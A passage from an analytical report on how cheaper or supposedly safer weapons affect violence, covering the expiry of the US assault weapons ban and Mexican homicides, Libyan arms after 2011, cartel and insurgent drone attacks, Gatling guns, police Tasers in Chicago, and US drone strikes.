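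Killicoat used several techniques to isolate the effect of rifle prices on war, and the result held up. But war clearly affects prices too. On average, prices rose in the period when a war began and fell once it was over, and the surplus rifles then kept prices low in neighbouring countries. The estimate is reasonable evidence that cheap rifles and war are correlated, but weaker evidence that cheap rifles cause war.

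Research on government weapons purchases provides stronger evidence of causation. In *Is Happiness Really a Warm Gun?*, Magesan and a co-author used changes in the cost of American weapons that were unrelated to the buyers' politics. Buying weapons made governments less likely to repress their opponents but more likely to face a civil war. The authors suggest that military investment provokes war in countries where the government would otherwise have used repression to keep an aggrieved opposition down. Easier access to weapons can therefore change the kind of violence a country suffers, as well as the amount.

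### The end of the American assault weapons ban

In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of 19 named semi-automatic weapons, including civilian versions of the AK and AR-15 rifles, and of others with certain military features. The law expired after ten years, in September 2004. Assault weapons then became legal to buy along most of the US side of the Mexican border, in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. They remained illegal to buy in California, which had had its own ban since 1989.

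*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) treated this as a natural experiment. Congress had set the expiry date ten years earlier, so the timing could not have been a response to violence in Mexico. After 2004, gun sales rose by about 15% in the three states, compared with 5% in California. Annual rifle production more than doubled in the three states and stayed the same in California.

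Distance matters because smugglers drive guns over the border one to three at a time, and a longer journey adds to the cost and the risk of arrest. Dube and colleagues cite a newspaper report that a handgun priced at $125 in San Diego sold for three times as much in Tijuana, just across the border, and for $500 or more further south. Drug cartels also controlled particular crossings, so the Tijuana cartel, based near California, would have had to enter a rival's territory to collect rifles from Texas.

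The researchers measured how homicides changed in each Mexican municipality between 2002–2004 and 2005–2006, then tested whether the change was larger near the border crossings of the three states than near California's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected the whole border equally, such as a national recession, and of lasting differences between municipalities. They stopped at 2006 because the Mexican government began a military campaign against the cartels that December, which set off a much larger wave of killing.

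In the main estimate, which covers 106 municipalities within 100 miles of the border, homicides rose 60% more at the crossings into the three states than 100 miles away. The average municipality was 57 miles from the border, so its predicted increase was smaller, at 26%. Dube and colleagues calculate that the end of the ban led to at least 238 additional deaths a year, about a fifth of all homicides in the area. A simpler comparison of the municipalities that touch the border gives between 160 and 270, depending on the adjustments. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 12% to 128% for the 60% figure, so we can be much more confident that the effect was positive than we can be about its size.

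Several details fit the explanation that rifles were responsible. Homicides rose within one quarter of the ban's expiry. Almost all the additional deaths were shootings, and killings by other means, gun suicides and accidents did not change. The Mexican army seized more rifles near the three states, but the change in handgun seizures was not statistically significant. The increase was steepest for seizures of several rifles in one place on one day, which suggests that organised groups were getting them. The rise in killings was also larger among young men with little schooling, the people most likely to work for cartels.

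The weakest part of the design is the comparison group. Only three of the 38 municipalities that touch the border lie next to California, so an unrelated change in those three after 2004 could distort the result. Including municipalities further inland doesn't help much, because beyond about 65 miles the nearest crossing is always into one of the other three states, never California. In their *Online Appendix to "Cross-Border Spillover"* (2013), Dube and colleagues report that the result holds for every distance limit they tried between 50 and 500 miles, but not at 25 miles, where only 17 municipalities remain.

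The estimates for border municipalities also shrink after an adjustment for policing and army activity, and the one for gun homicides then falls just short of statistical significance. Dube and colleagues reply that police and soldiers respond to violence, so this adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. That is a fair defence, but it also means the data can't fully separate the effect of guns from that of a crackdown.

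#### Why local politics mattered

One party, the PRI, dominated Mexican politics for about seven decades. Its mayors and police often took bribes from a cartel and let it operate, so rivals had little reason to contest its territory. When other parties began to win local elections, a cartel could no longer count on the next mayor to keep the bargain. Rivals moved in, and politicians gained votes by pursuing traffickers.

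Dube and colleagues measured competition by the effective number of parties, 1 / Σ*s*², where *s* is each party's share of the vote. Two parties with half the vote each give a value of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. The average in the border area before the ban ended was 2.2. The end of the ban would have added an estimated 118 homicides a year if every municipality had been at that average, and 444 if every municipality had been at about 2.6.

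Competition mattered even more in the third of municipalities with above-average drug crime. But the researchers found no clear increase in homicides in those that had only average competition. A large drug trade was apparently not enough for the additional rifles to lead to more killings while the old arrangements held.

This may also help explain why most studies of the 1994 ban found small or mixed effects on crime within the United States. The harm from an additional rifle seems to have depended heavily on whether it went to an American household or to a cartel that had lost its protection, which is another example of the composition effect. An estimate of harm per rifle based only on American buyers would have missed most of the harm.

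Dube and colleagues found that when the ban began in 1994, killings near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico did not fall relative to those near California. They should have fallen if access to rifles always drives homicide. The paper attributes the result to politics, because the PRI still dominated the border area and the effective number of parties there was only 1.7.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between municipalities. The 1994 estimate is uncertain enough to include a fall of about a third, which would nearly cancel a 60% rise. Dube and colleagues also point out that a ban stops new sales but leaves existing guns in circulation, so starting and ending a ban need not have opposite effects. For the same reason, they warn that restoring the ban might not reduce killings in Mexico quickly. The two periods also differed in other ways. By 2004, cross-border trade had grown, and Mexican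 cartels had taken over much of the cocaine business from Colombian ones.

#### Criticism and later studies

When the study came out, KPBS (2013), a San Diego broadcaster, objected that nobody had good data on weapons trafficking. American officials had linked 68,000 of 99,000 guns seized in Mexico between 2007 and 2011 to the United States, but Mexico had not let them examine every gun it seized. The lack of good data makes it very hard to count the guns that cross the border, and nobody can trace the additional rifles from an American shop to a Mexican killing. It matters less for the homicide estimates, which come from official death records.

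*Homicides in Mexico and the expiration of the U.S. federal assault weapons ban* (Chicoine, 2017) reached a similar result by a different method. Chicoine compared municipalities on either side of a close mayoral election, where chance plays a large part in who wins, and examined how the gap between them changed after the ban ended. Gun homicides rose, with a larger effect near the border, but other violent crime did not. This design doesn't depend on three municipalities next to California, which addresses one of the main doubts about the earlier study.

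Data on trafficking have since improved. The Conversation describes leaked records of almost 24,000 guns recovered in Mexico between late 2018 and late 2020. American officials traced more than 15,000 of them to the United States. In *Trigger Warning*, McDougal and Campbell (2026) combined inspection records of American gun dealers with data on more than 12,000 trafficked firearms. Each time inspectors cited a dealer for a violation, the number of trafficked guns from that dealer fell by 20–44%. Some traffickers may have moved to another shop, so the total flow probably fell by less. Even so, the result suggests that modest enforcement at gun shops can make guns harder for cartels to get.

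### Libya's weapons after 2011

Muammar Gaddafi's government controlled between 400,000 and a million firearms and kept them in depots all over Libya, probably so it could arm the population against an invader. During the 2011 civil war, it lost control of many of these depots within months. Weapons suddenly became easier to obtain throughout the region, for reasons that had little to do with conditions in the neighbouring countries. But smugglers chose where to take them, so the places that received Libyan arms are not a random sample.

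Marsh (2017), in *Brothers Came Back with Weapons*, finds that in Mali the arms gave non-state armed groups abilities they had lacked. Hundreds of Tuareg fighters drove home from Libya with heavy machine guns, mortars and anti-tank weapons, which had been scarce in Mali. They joined local separatists and began a rebellion in January 2012, and within three months the government had lost much of the north. Heavy machine guns mounted on off-road vehicles were particularly useful in the desert because they gave the rebels speed and firepower.

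Libyan weapons mattered less as the war went on. French troops later seized tons of arms in Mali, most of which had come from the Malian army. Retreating soldiers had abandoned their depots, and the weapons in each depot helped the rebels capture the next. The effect of the Libyan weapons is also hard to separate from that of the men who brought them, because nobody knows how the rebellion would have gone if the same fighters had returned with only rifles.

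In Egypt's Sinai peninsula, Libyan arms again gave local groups weapons that had been rare. Smugglers crossed Sinai to supply buyers in Gaza, who paid high prices, and also sold weapons to people along the way. Some clans mounted anti-aircraft guns on pickup trucks, and fighters hit an army helicopter with a heavy machine gun. Egypt could not easily respond because its peace treaty with Israel limited the forces it could station in parts of Sinai, and many police had reportedly left their posts during the 2011 uprising.

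Marsh thinks the Libyan arms probably did not give groups in Gaza or Syria new abilities, although both places received large quantities. In Gaza, Hamas could already make rockets and had long received weapons through Iran and Sudan. Syrian rebels got arms from defecting soldiers, captured depots and foreign donors, but they were short of ammunition, so the Libyan supplies probably helped them keep fighting. Marsh relies partly on press reports of 75 seizures, and warns that governments don't announce every seizure and journalists don't report every announcement.

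Chávez and Swed (2024), in *Conflict contagion via weapons proliferation out of collapsed states*, give the weapons a larger role. They compared United Nations reports on smuggling with data on where violence occurred. In their own summary of the work, they describe four main land routes across 11 countries and one route by air and sea to the Middle East. Violence clustered and grew worse at the ends of these routes. Chávez and Swed conclude that the arms were critical to the rise of violent groups in the region.

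The pattern on the map is not enough to show that easier access to guns caused more violence. Smugglers take guns to places where people will pay for them, so violence would cluster at the ends of their routes even if the guns had no effect. Tunisia, for example, borders Libya, but Marsh found that fewer weapons went there than to Mali or Egypt, most likely because Tunisia had less crime and political violence and its government tried to stop the trade.

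The two accounts also disagree about Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group. Chávez and Swed call it a key consumer of Libyan weapons. Marsh notes that United Nations investigators could not verify reports that Libyan weapons reached the group, and that it captured very large stocks of weapons from Nigeria's army and police. Marsh's caution seems justified on the present evidence.

They agree that the outflow was brief. Marsh dates its decline to the period after 2013, when French troops were intercepting convoys in the Sahel and Egypt was restricting smuggling into Gaza. Fighting also resumed inside Libya in 2014, and Libyans wanted the guns for themselves. By 2016 a Kalashnikov there cost about $1,300, which suggests the country no longer had a surplus.

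### More groups, deadlier fighting and new places

Libya's weapons may have increased the number of armed groups as well as their strength. In *Libyan Arms and Regional Instability* (2014), the political scientist Francesco Strazzari observes that weapons and new armed groups spread together. Existing movements split, and a market in armed protection developed. He cautions that the available evidence does not establish a strict causal relationship.

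Easy access to guns could plausibly explain the splintering. In *Conflict Specific Capital*, an earlier article, Marsh links the form of a civil war to the availability of weapons and to who controls how fighters get them. A fighter who quarrels with commanders may have to leave unarmed if they hand out all the guns, but if anyone can buy a gun in the nearest market, the fighter can leave with some friends and start a new group. Cheap weapons could thus make a rebellion harder to lead, and also harder to end, because a government has to negotiate with more people.

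The evidence that easier access made violence deadlier is strongest in Mexico, where two different study designs support it. Weapons from Libya also affected where fighting broke out or grew worse, most clearly in northern Mali. In neither case would the number of additional guns alone have predicted the harm. Gaza received many weapons but already had similar ones, and Mexican towns where the old political bargains held seem to have had few additional deaths after new rifles arrived. Easier access did the most harm where armed groups lacked comparable weapons and the arrangements that had restrained them were already failing.

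## What changed when armed drones became cheap?

Small commercial drones now let insurgents and criminals attack from the air, which few could do before. Some Mexican cartels use basic models that cost about $700 and that anyone in Mexico can order online, according to *Narco-drones* (2025), an article on Notes de Seguretat, a Catalan government blog. NPR's *Colombia deploys armed drones in escalating fight against drug gangs* puts the price in Colombia at about $1,000. After inflation, that is roughly the average price Killicoat found for a Kalashnikov in the Americas, though explosives, training and lost drones add to the cost of an attack.

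### From filming to bombing

*Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) describes how Islamic State began using drones in 2014 to watch its enemies and film propaganda, and was attacking with them by 2016. Its leaders knew they could not match the money and equipment of the American-led coalition. They set up a drone unit, bought parts through front companies in Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and tested the drones in the territory they held in Syria and Iraq.

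Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from drones since at least 2017, according to Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*. They had also started with surveillance. In Colombia, residents of Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador, reported in 2018 that armed groups were using drones to watch over coca crops. A year later the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives there, the first Colombian case documented in the UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026). Attacks remained rare until 2024. Suitable drones were therefore on sale for years before most groups armed them, so low prices alone can't explain why attacks increased when they did.

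### How many groups have used them

ACLED, an organisation that monitors political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED includes a group in this total after a single attack, so a militia that has dropped one grenade counts as much as a cartel with dozens of attacks. When it counts attacks, it counts each event once, whether the event kills nobody or fifty people. The two totals therefore measure how widely and how often groups use drones, but not how much harm they cause.

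ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its figures suggest that fewer groups are now starting to use drones. If 58 groups began in 2025, the other 411 began earlier, or about 103 a year if they all began in the previous four years. Some probably began before then, but about 180 would have had to for 2025 to match the average. In several countries attacks still increased, as groups that already had drones used them more.

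*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The best-known users there include the Houthis in Yemen, who got advanced drones through Iran. Mexico, Colombia and the Sahel account for far fewer attacks, but they are better places to study the effect of low prices because groups there rely more on drones that anyone can buy.

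### Mexico

*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counted 221 incidents in five years. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the report (2026), 27 of them were fatal and 77 people died. Almost nine in ten incidents killed nobody, and there was about one death for every three incidents. The cartel drone is therefore not a particularly deadly weapon when measured by harm per use.

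Nobody knows the true number of attacks, however. A study by Håvard Haugstvedt found 44 incidents between 2017 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). Armament Research Services gives 260 attacks for 2023 alone, more than Doctor and colleagues found in five years. Deaths attract more attention than near misses, so most of the unrecorded attacks probably killed nobody. If so, the true death rate per attack is lower than one in three, but people in the affected villages have lived through many more attacks than the 221 recorded.

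Attacks also tend to come in bursts, and a national total is a poor guide to how often any particular village is attacked. La Nueva Familia Michoacana, a cartel, had 6 recorded incidents in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, and 15 of the 20 fell within 72 hours. Another cartel, CJNG, attacked villagers in one part of Michoacán in February, April, July, October and December 2025 and again in January 2026, according to Riviera Maya News' *CJNG resumes explosive drone attacks in Michoacán one month after leader's death*.

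Most of the attacks took place in central Mexico, above all in Michoacán and Guerrero, but in recent years they have spread to other regions, including the US border. In October 2025 three drones carrying explosives struck a state prosecutor's office in Baja California and damaged vehicles, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2026). Nobody died, but Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* argues that the attack showed that a heavily protected compound was vulnerable.

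Displacement is probably the largest harm that a death rate leaves out. In May 2026 a criminal group called Los Ardillos attacked villages in Guerrero with explosives dropped from drones, and between 800 and 1,000 families fled (Janetsky, *Mexican cartel armed with explosives launched from drones attacks rural communities*, 2026). Assuming four people per family, 3,200 to 4,000 people left their homes within a few days. Researchers at Ibero University recorded at least 15,795 displaced people in all of 2025 (Mexico Daily Post, *Forced displacement in Mexico*, 2026). The Guerrero attacks would add little to a death rate; *Up to 1,000 Families Flee as Cartel Drones Hit Mexico's Guerrero* (The Rio Times, 2026) mentions at least one injury.

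Drones were only one reason these families left. Los Ardillos also used heavy weapons, and the area had suffered years of cartel violence. Community groups supplied the number of families, and the Associated Press (2026) notes that few official figures on displacement exist. The Ibero researchers also heard that armed groups used drones to spy on communities before attacking them. A drone used this way can add to the harm without appearing in any count of drone attacks.

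Doctor and colleagues found that cartels used armed drones most often against civilians, community defence forces and rival groups, and less often against police and soldiers.

### Colombia

Colombian attacks have risen much faster, although the available counts differ.

| Source of the count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 | 3.9 times |
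| Ministry of Defence | 0 | 61 | 333 | 5.5 times |
| Security forces | not given | 119 | 277 | 2.3 times |

The first two rows come from The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The third comes from *27.000 combatientes y récord en disputas* (Cajiao, Arias and Tobo, 2026), a report by the Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank. According to UNMAS, the ministry counts only "effective" attacks on the security forces, so it is odd that its 2025 figure is higher than the forces' own total. We can be confident that attacks at least doubled, but not that they rose more than fivefold.

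The rise continued in 2026. *318 ataques con drones contra la Fuerza Pública en 2026* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026) reports that the Ideas for Peace Foundation counted 318 attacks on the security forces by 1 October, or about one every 20 hours. By November the total had reached 358, according to Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026). ACLED recorded attacks in 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 in 2024.

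The UN (2026) counted 121 incidents in Colombia between January and May 2026, with 21 people killed and 145 wounded. That is about one death for every six incidents, half the Mexican rate. But Colombia had 24 incidents a month, while Mexico had fewer than four. Despite the lower harm per use, drones therefore killed more than three times as many people a month in Colombia, about four compared with just over one in Mexico. The two counts use different methods, but a separate Colombian figure supports the low rate. The military reported roughly 400 attacks and nearly 60 dead soldiers and police between April 2024 and January 2026, according to Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026). That is about one death for every seven attacks.

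Civilians made up 32% of the people killed or wounded in the attacks the UN counted. Fourteen of those attacks hit homes and three hit schools. UNMAS adds that people on the ground can't tell an armed drone from one that is only watching them, so unarmed flights also cause fear. It also attributes to drones a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, but the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so those totals must include other causes.

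By 2025 almost all of Colombia's major armed groups seem to have had armed drones. Yet the security forces attributed 237 of that year's 277 drone attacks to one organisation, the Central General Staff, a faction that rejected the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. The number of groups with drones would therefore be a poor guide to the number of attacks.

Colombia's drone rules rest partly on a per-use safety argument. UNMAS reports that a drone weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms needs no authorisation, because the rules class it as low risk. That is reasonable for farmers, surveyors and film-makers. The number of registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025, although some owners were probably registering drones they already had. Even with hundreds of attacks a year, the average flight may be very safe. But armed groups mostly use drones in the same weight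 range, so a risk category based on weight puts their flights in the same class as a farmer's.

### The Sahel and Nigeria

JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began using drones in 2023. ACLED has since recorded more than 100 cases of drone violence by the group (Serwat 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*). A few months earlier, *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass 2025) had reported at least 17 armed attacks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo. The gap is too large for a few extra months to explain, so the two counts probably use different definitions or sources.

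The Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates in Nigeria and around Lake Chad, has used drones much less. ACLED attributes 16 drone incidents to it since 2024. Ten were attacks, and in the other six ISWAP gathered intelligence or scouted military targets before ground assaults. Scouting flights may make the assaults that follow much deadlier, even though they kill nobody directly.

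Researchers disagree about basic facts in this region, such as whether Islamic State's Sahel branch used armed drones in Niger before 2026. Dass reports that the group used attack drones at Eknewan in May 2025, in an attack that killed 64 soldiers. Serwat says that if the group used an armed drone at Niamey airport in January 2026, it was the first time it had done so in Niger. Even if Dass is right, it is unclear how many of the 64 deaths the drones caused. Abdi Guled, an analyst whom Dass interviewed, describes the typical African drone attack as cheap and disruptive, with limited destructive power.

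### Why some groups adopt drones and others don't

Almost any armed group can afford a $1,000 drone. Whether a group meets the condition *v* > *p* + *t* + *m* + *qF* must therefore depend mostly on how much the drone is worth to the group, how hard it is to learn to use the drone and how hard it is to keep up a supply.

Dass emphasises organisation and leadership. Islamic State could run a drone programme because it had specialists, a budget and a chain of command. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen took up drones in 2023 under a leader who wanted to improve its image while it was in decline.

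Armed groups seem to gain drone skills when people bring them from elsewhere. According to a UN report that Dass cites, 13 Islamic State trainers arrived in the Lake Chad area in late 2024, and ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack that December. JNIM's drone activity increased after a colonel with links to a separatist group's drone operations joined it in mid-2024. A sustained campaign of attacks evidently takes more training than flying a commercial drone, which takes little.

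Armed groups' use of drones also depends on their suppliers. Groups that hold territory can protect their smuggling routes and practise without interference. Cartels depend on commercial sellers, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes research into where that dependence might make them vulnerable. The Houthis have passed drone expertise to al-Qaeda in Yemen despite their ideological differences.

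Armed groups elsewhere have learned from the war in Ukraine. Separatists in Mali now use a type of drone that first appeared in that war, and Dass mentions allegations that Ukrainian military intelligence gave them drones and training. UNMAS cites reports that members of Latin American criminal organisations, mainly Mexicans and Colombians, have volunteered for Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to use drones. At least 31 African countries have acquired drones, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group suggested to Dass that drone strikes on armed groups may have led those groups to use drones themselves.

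Al-Shabaab, the Somali insurgent group, does not fit this explanation well. It controls territory, recruits engineers, has contacts with the Houthis and was using drones to film and coordinate attacks by 2020. Yet Dass found that it had not attacked with an armed drone as of October 2025. Its existing weapons may have worked well enough that it had less to gain from armed drones. Dass thinks groups like this will eventually use them. But most of the examples are groups that did adopt armed drones, so we don't know how many others had trainers, territory and money and still chose not to.

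### Did drones add violence or replace other weapons?

In the Michoacán villages that CJNG attacked repeatedly, the cartel first used firearms and later drones, so drones at least partly replaced guns there. Some of the attacks would have happened without drones, though perhaps less often or from closer range.

The Colombian evidence is harder to interpret. UNMAS reports that incidents involving improvised bombs rose from 167 in 2024 to 414 in 2025, while landmine incidents fell from 120 to 79. If groups had simply switched from mines to drones, the two changes should have been closer in size. But it is unclear how many of the 414 incidents involved drones.

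The available data are too inconsistent to settle whether drones in Colombia mainly added to the harm or replaced other weapons. The Red Cross counted 965 people killed or injured by explosives there in 2025, according to The Bogotá Post, an increase of about 245 people (34%). In the UN count for early 2026, each drone incident killed or wounded 1.4 people on average. At that rate, the growth in drone attacks in 2025 would have caused about 150 additional casualties using ACLED's count of attacks, 220 using the security forces' count and 370 using the ministry's. If the figure is 150, drones explain part of the rise and other explosives explain the rest. If it is 370, drones added more casualties than the whole increase, so other explosives must have hurt fewer people than before. The Red Cross may also count different victims from the UN.

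Colombia's conflict was also getting worse for other reasons. A ceasefire broke down in March 2024, and UNMAS thinks this probably contributed to that year's drone attacks. Cajiao and colleagues report that armed groups grew by 23.5% in 2025 and that clashes between them rose from 86 to 115. Displacement rose by 85%, largely because of a war between two groups in the Catatumbo region. Homicides rose by only about 3%, to 13,722. Drones kill dozens of people a year, too few to change that total noticeably, so the small rise doesn't show that they replaced other weapons.

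A natural experiment like the end of the American assault weapons ban would help, but online shops sell drones almost everywhere at once. Researchers would need a place where drones became harder to get for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

### The cost of defence

In December 2025 Colombia's government announced a national "Anti-Drone Shield", a system of fixed, vehicle-mounted and portable equipment. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 billion, while UNMAS gives $1.69 billion. At $1,000 each, $1.9 billion would buy 1.9 million drones.

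That comparison exaggerates the imbalance. A defence system would last for years and might stop thousands of attacks, so its cost should be weighed against the deaths, damage and displacement it prevents, not against the price of a drone. The defender's real disadvantage is that the attacker chooses where to strike. Spending $1.9 billion across the 41 municipalities attacked in 2025 would provide about $46 million for each, and an armed group could still attack a different one. Gutiérrez Restrepo (2026) reports in *El escudo antidrones que no llegó y una amenaza que sigue creciendo* that experts doubted the shield would be enough.

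ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) reports that the government still had not signed a contract for the project in mid-November 2026, and that the new administration has called it neither financially nor technically viable. The army did sign a smaller contract, worth 60 billion pesos, for equipment to protect Catatumbo, but almost a year later the devices failed their tests, according to Semana's *Primicia* (2026). Armed groups don't have to hold tenders or answer to auditors, so they can replace their equipment much faster.

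Signal jammers are one alternative, but they can disrupt civilian communications, and they don't work on drones guided by cable, which the UN recorded in Colombia in 2026. Restrictions on supply have had mixed results. Camilo Mendoza, a retired Colombian air force major, told the Associated Press that groups began making their own drones as legal imports became harder. In November police found three 3D printers in the city of Pasto that were making drone parts and components for explosives, and arrested five suspected members of the Central General Staff. Police can look for such workshops, but Mendoza also thinks that local production is cheaper for the groups than importing finished drones.

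Governments can regain some of the advantage they lose when their opponents get cheap drones. In Myanmar, cheap drones helped resistance forces overrun army positions after the 2021 coup. Horsey reports that the army has since improved its own drones and countermeasures with Chinese and Russian support. This has reduced but not ended the rebels' advantage, and the war has become deadlier as each side adapts to the other.

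## Did weapons said to be safer per use stay safer as more people used them?

Unlike the insurgents and cartels who fitted explosives to commercial drones, inventors, police forces and governments have openly claimed that certain weapons spare people. They compared each new weapon with something worse, such as a large army, a police pistol, a bomb from a jet or a frightened soldier. The comparison misleads if people use the new weapon where they would once have used something milder, or nothing.

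### The Gatling gun

Richard Gatling patented a machine gun with six revolving barrels in November 1862, during the American Civil War. He explained why he invented it in a letter that HistoryNet dates to 1877 and American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun* prints in part. In Indianapolis in 1861, he had watched soldiers leave for the front and come back wounded, sick or dead. Most of the deaths were from sickness and exposure. He thought a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for big armies, so fewer men would face battle and disease.

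Gatling was right about disease, which killed about twice as many soldiers in the American Civil War as combat did. But his argument assumes that an army needs a fixed amount of firepower, so that if each soldier supplies a hundred times as much, the army can shrink to a hundredth of its size. The amount an army needs depends on its enemy, and an enemy who buys the same gun cancels the reduction. Gatling also considered only the deaths on the side that owned the gun.

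The colonial wars of the late nineteenth century came closest to what Gatling described, because often only one side had machine guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian force with Maxim guns (a later, fully automatic design), artillery and modern rifles lost about 50 men and killed 10,000 or more. In the First World War, both sides had machine guns. Governments mobilised more than 60 million men, and about nine million of them died. Gatling had predicted that armies would shrink, but they grew, though more because of conscription and railways than machine guns. Disease caused a smaller share of deaths than in his day, mainly because sanitation and medicine had improved.

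### Police Tasers

A Taser fires two barbed darts on wires and stuns the target with an electric current. Police departments adopted it as a safer way to subdue people who resist, and several large American departments have bought more because they believe Tasers reduce police shootings. Any such reduction depends on officers using the Taser in place of a gun.

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) explains why weapons said to be safer per use might not stay safer as more people use them. An officer who wants to make an arrest can talk, use physical force or fire a gun, and each option takes time and carries some risk of injury and punishment. A Taser is less likely than a gun to kill the suspect or to bring the officer a charge of excessive force. It may also be less risky for the officer than a struggle and quicker than talking. Officers may therefore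 use it in place of a gun, a struggle or a conversation. Researchers call over-reliance on Tasers "lazy cop syndrome".

Until March 2010, the Chicago police department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. Ba and Grogger studied the effect with the difference-in-differences method, which Dube and colleagues also used at the Mexican border. They compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout, using reports of 36,112 incidents between 2005 and 2015.

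| Incidents per 100 officers per month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants and trainers, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants and trainers, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, total use of force rose by 0.53 among patrol officers and by 0.25 among sergeants. The difference of 0.28 is the estimated effect of the new policy, just over a tenth of patrol officers' earlier rate. Taser incidents rose by about 0.52 and other kinds of force fell by about 0.23, so a little under half of the new Taser incidents replaced other force, almost all of it milder. The 0.28 estimate is only marginally significant, and reporting rules may inflate it, because Chicago officers had to report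 every Taser incident but had to report minor force against a passive suspect only if the suspect had or alleged an injury.

Late in 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and made officers retrain. The manufacturer had added material to the training on health risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Taser use by both groups then fell by about half. For this second period, Ba and Grogger estimate that giving patrol officers Tasers reduced their total use of force by about 14%.

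The estimated fall in the use of force calls for caution because it comes entirely from a rise among sergeants. The table shows that patrol officers used force about as often after they got Tasers as before (2.63 incidents compared with 2.59). The estimate is correct only if patrol officers without Tasers would have increased their use of force as much as the sergeants did. The estimates also imply that each additional Taser incident prevented about 1.7 others, which is more than simple replacement could explain.

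#### Guns and injuries

Neither period shows a clear change in police use of firearms. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) also found no decrease. But Chicago police used firearms in only 733 incidents in eleven years, so the margin of error is wide. For the years after retraining, the 2018 estimates are compatible with anything from a very large fall to a rise of about a fifth. The Chicago data therefore provide little good evidence either way on whether Tasers replaced guns.

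Officers can substitute Tasers for guns in a training exercise. In an experiment that Ba and Grogger describe, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns against potentially lethal resistance, compared with 7 of 32 who also had Tasers. Officers may have less time to choose between the two weapons in a real encounter.

Injuries to Chicago officers fell after the change, but injuries to suspects did not change significantly. Most earlier studies had credited Tasers with reducing injuries per incident to both. One likely explanation is that Tasers didn't replace what their advocates expected them to. Suspects were injured in 37% of Taser incidents, compared with 58% for firearms, 41% for major force such as punches and batons, and 22% for intermediate force such as pepper spray and dogs. Officers were injured in 16.5% of Taser incidents, the lowest rate for any kind of force in the data.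 On these rates, using a Taser instead of another kind of force would usually reduce injuries to officers, but would reduce injuries to suspects only if it replaced firearms or major force. These are raw rates, which don't account for how violently the suspect resisted or how serious the injury was.

Elsewhere, the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007. Uses of force also rose sharply in Orlando but fell in Austin. None of these counts can separate the Taser's effect from that of rising crime. Podratsky, in a student thesis, finds that extending Tasers to all patrol officers cancels the gains in officer safety from having a Taser programme. That would be a composition effect, with the weapon safer when only selected officers carry it, but officers in Chicago became safer after the same kind of extension.

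Most police in England and Wales carry no gun, so a Taser there can seldom replace one. The Home Office at first limited Tasers to firearms officers and later extended them to other trained officers. According to its statistics, police used Tasers about 10,000 times in 2013 and more than 30,000 times a year by 2020, although a new recording system accounts for part of the rise. A "use" includes drawing or aiming the weapon, and officers fired it in roughly one case in ten. Police fire guns in fewer than 20 operations in a typical year. Even if Tasers prevented several times that many shootings, nearly all of the 30,000 uses must have replaced batons, spray, physical force or talking. Some of those uses may still have reduced harm, since a person who surrenders at the sight of a Taser avoids being hit with a baton.

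### Drone strikes

In May 2013 President Barack Obama said that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties. Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* contrasts the remark with a military study that found the opposite.

Obama's claim had a reasonable technical basis. A text in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war points out that a drone can circle for long periods and send back live video before its crew fires a guided missile. This can reduce the risk to civilians if the crew strictly follows the law. But a precise missile doesn't protect civilians if the crew has picked the wrong person. Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, think such mistakes probably explain why drones killed so many civilians.

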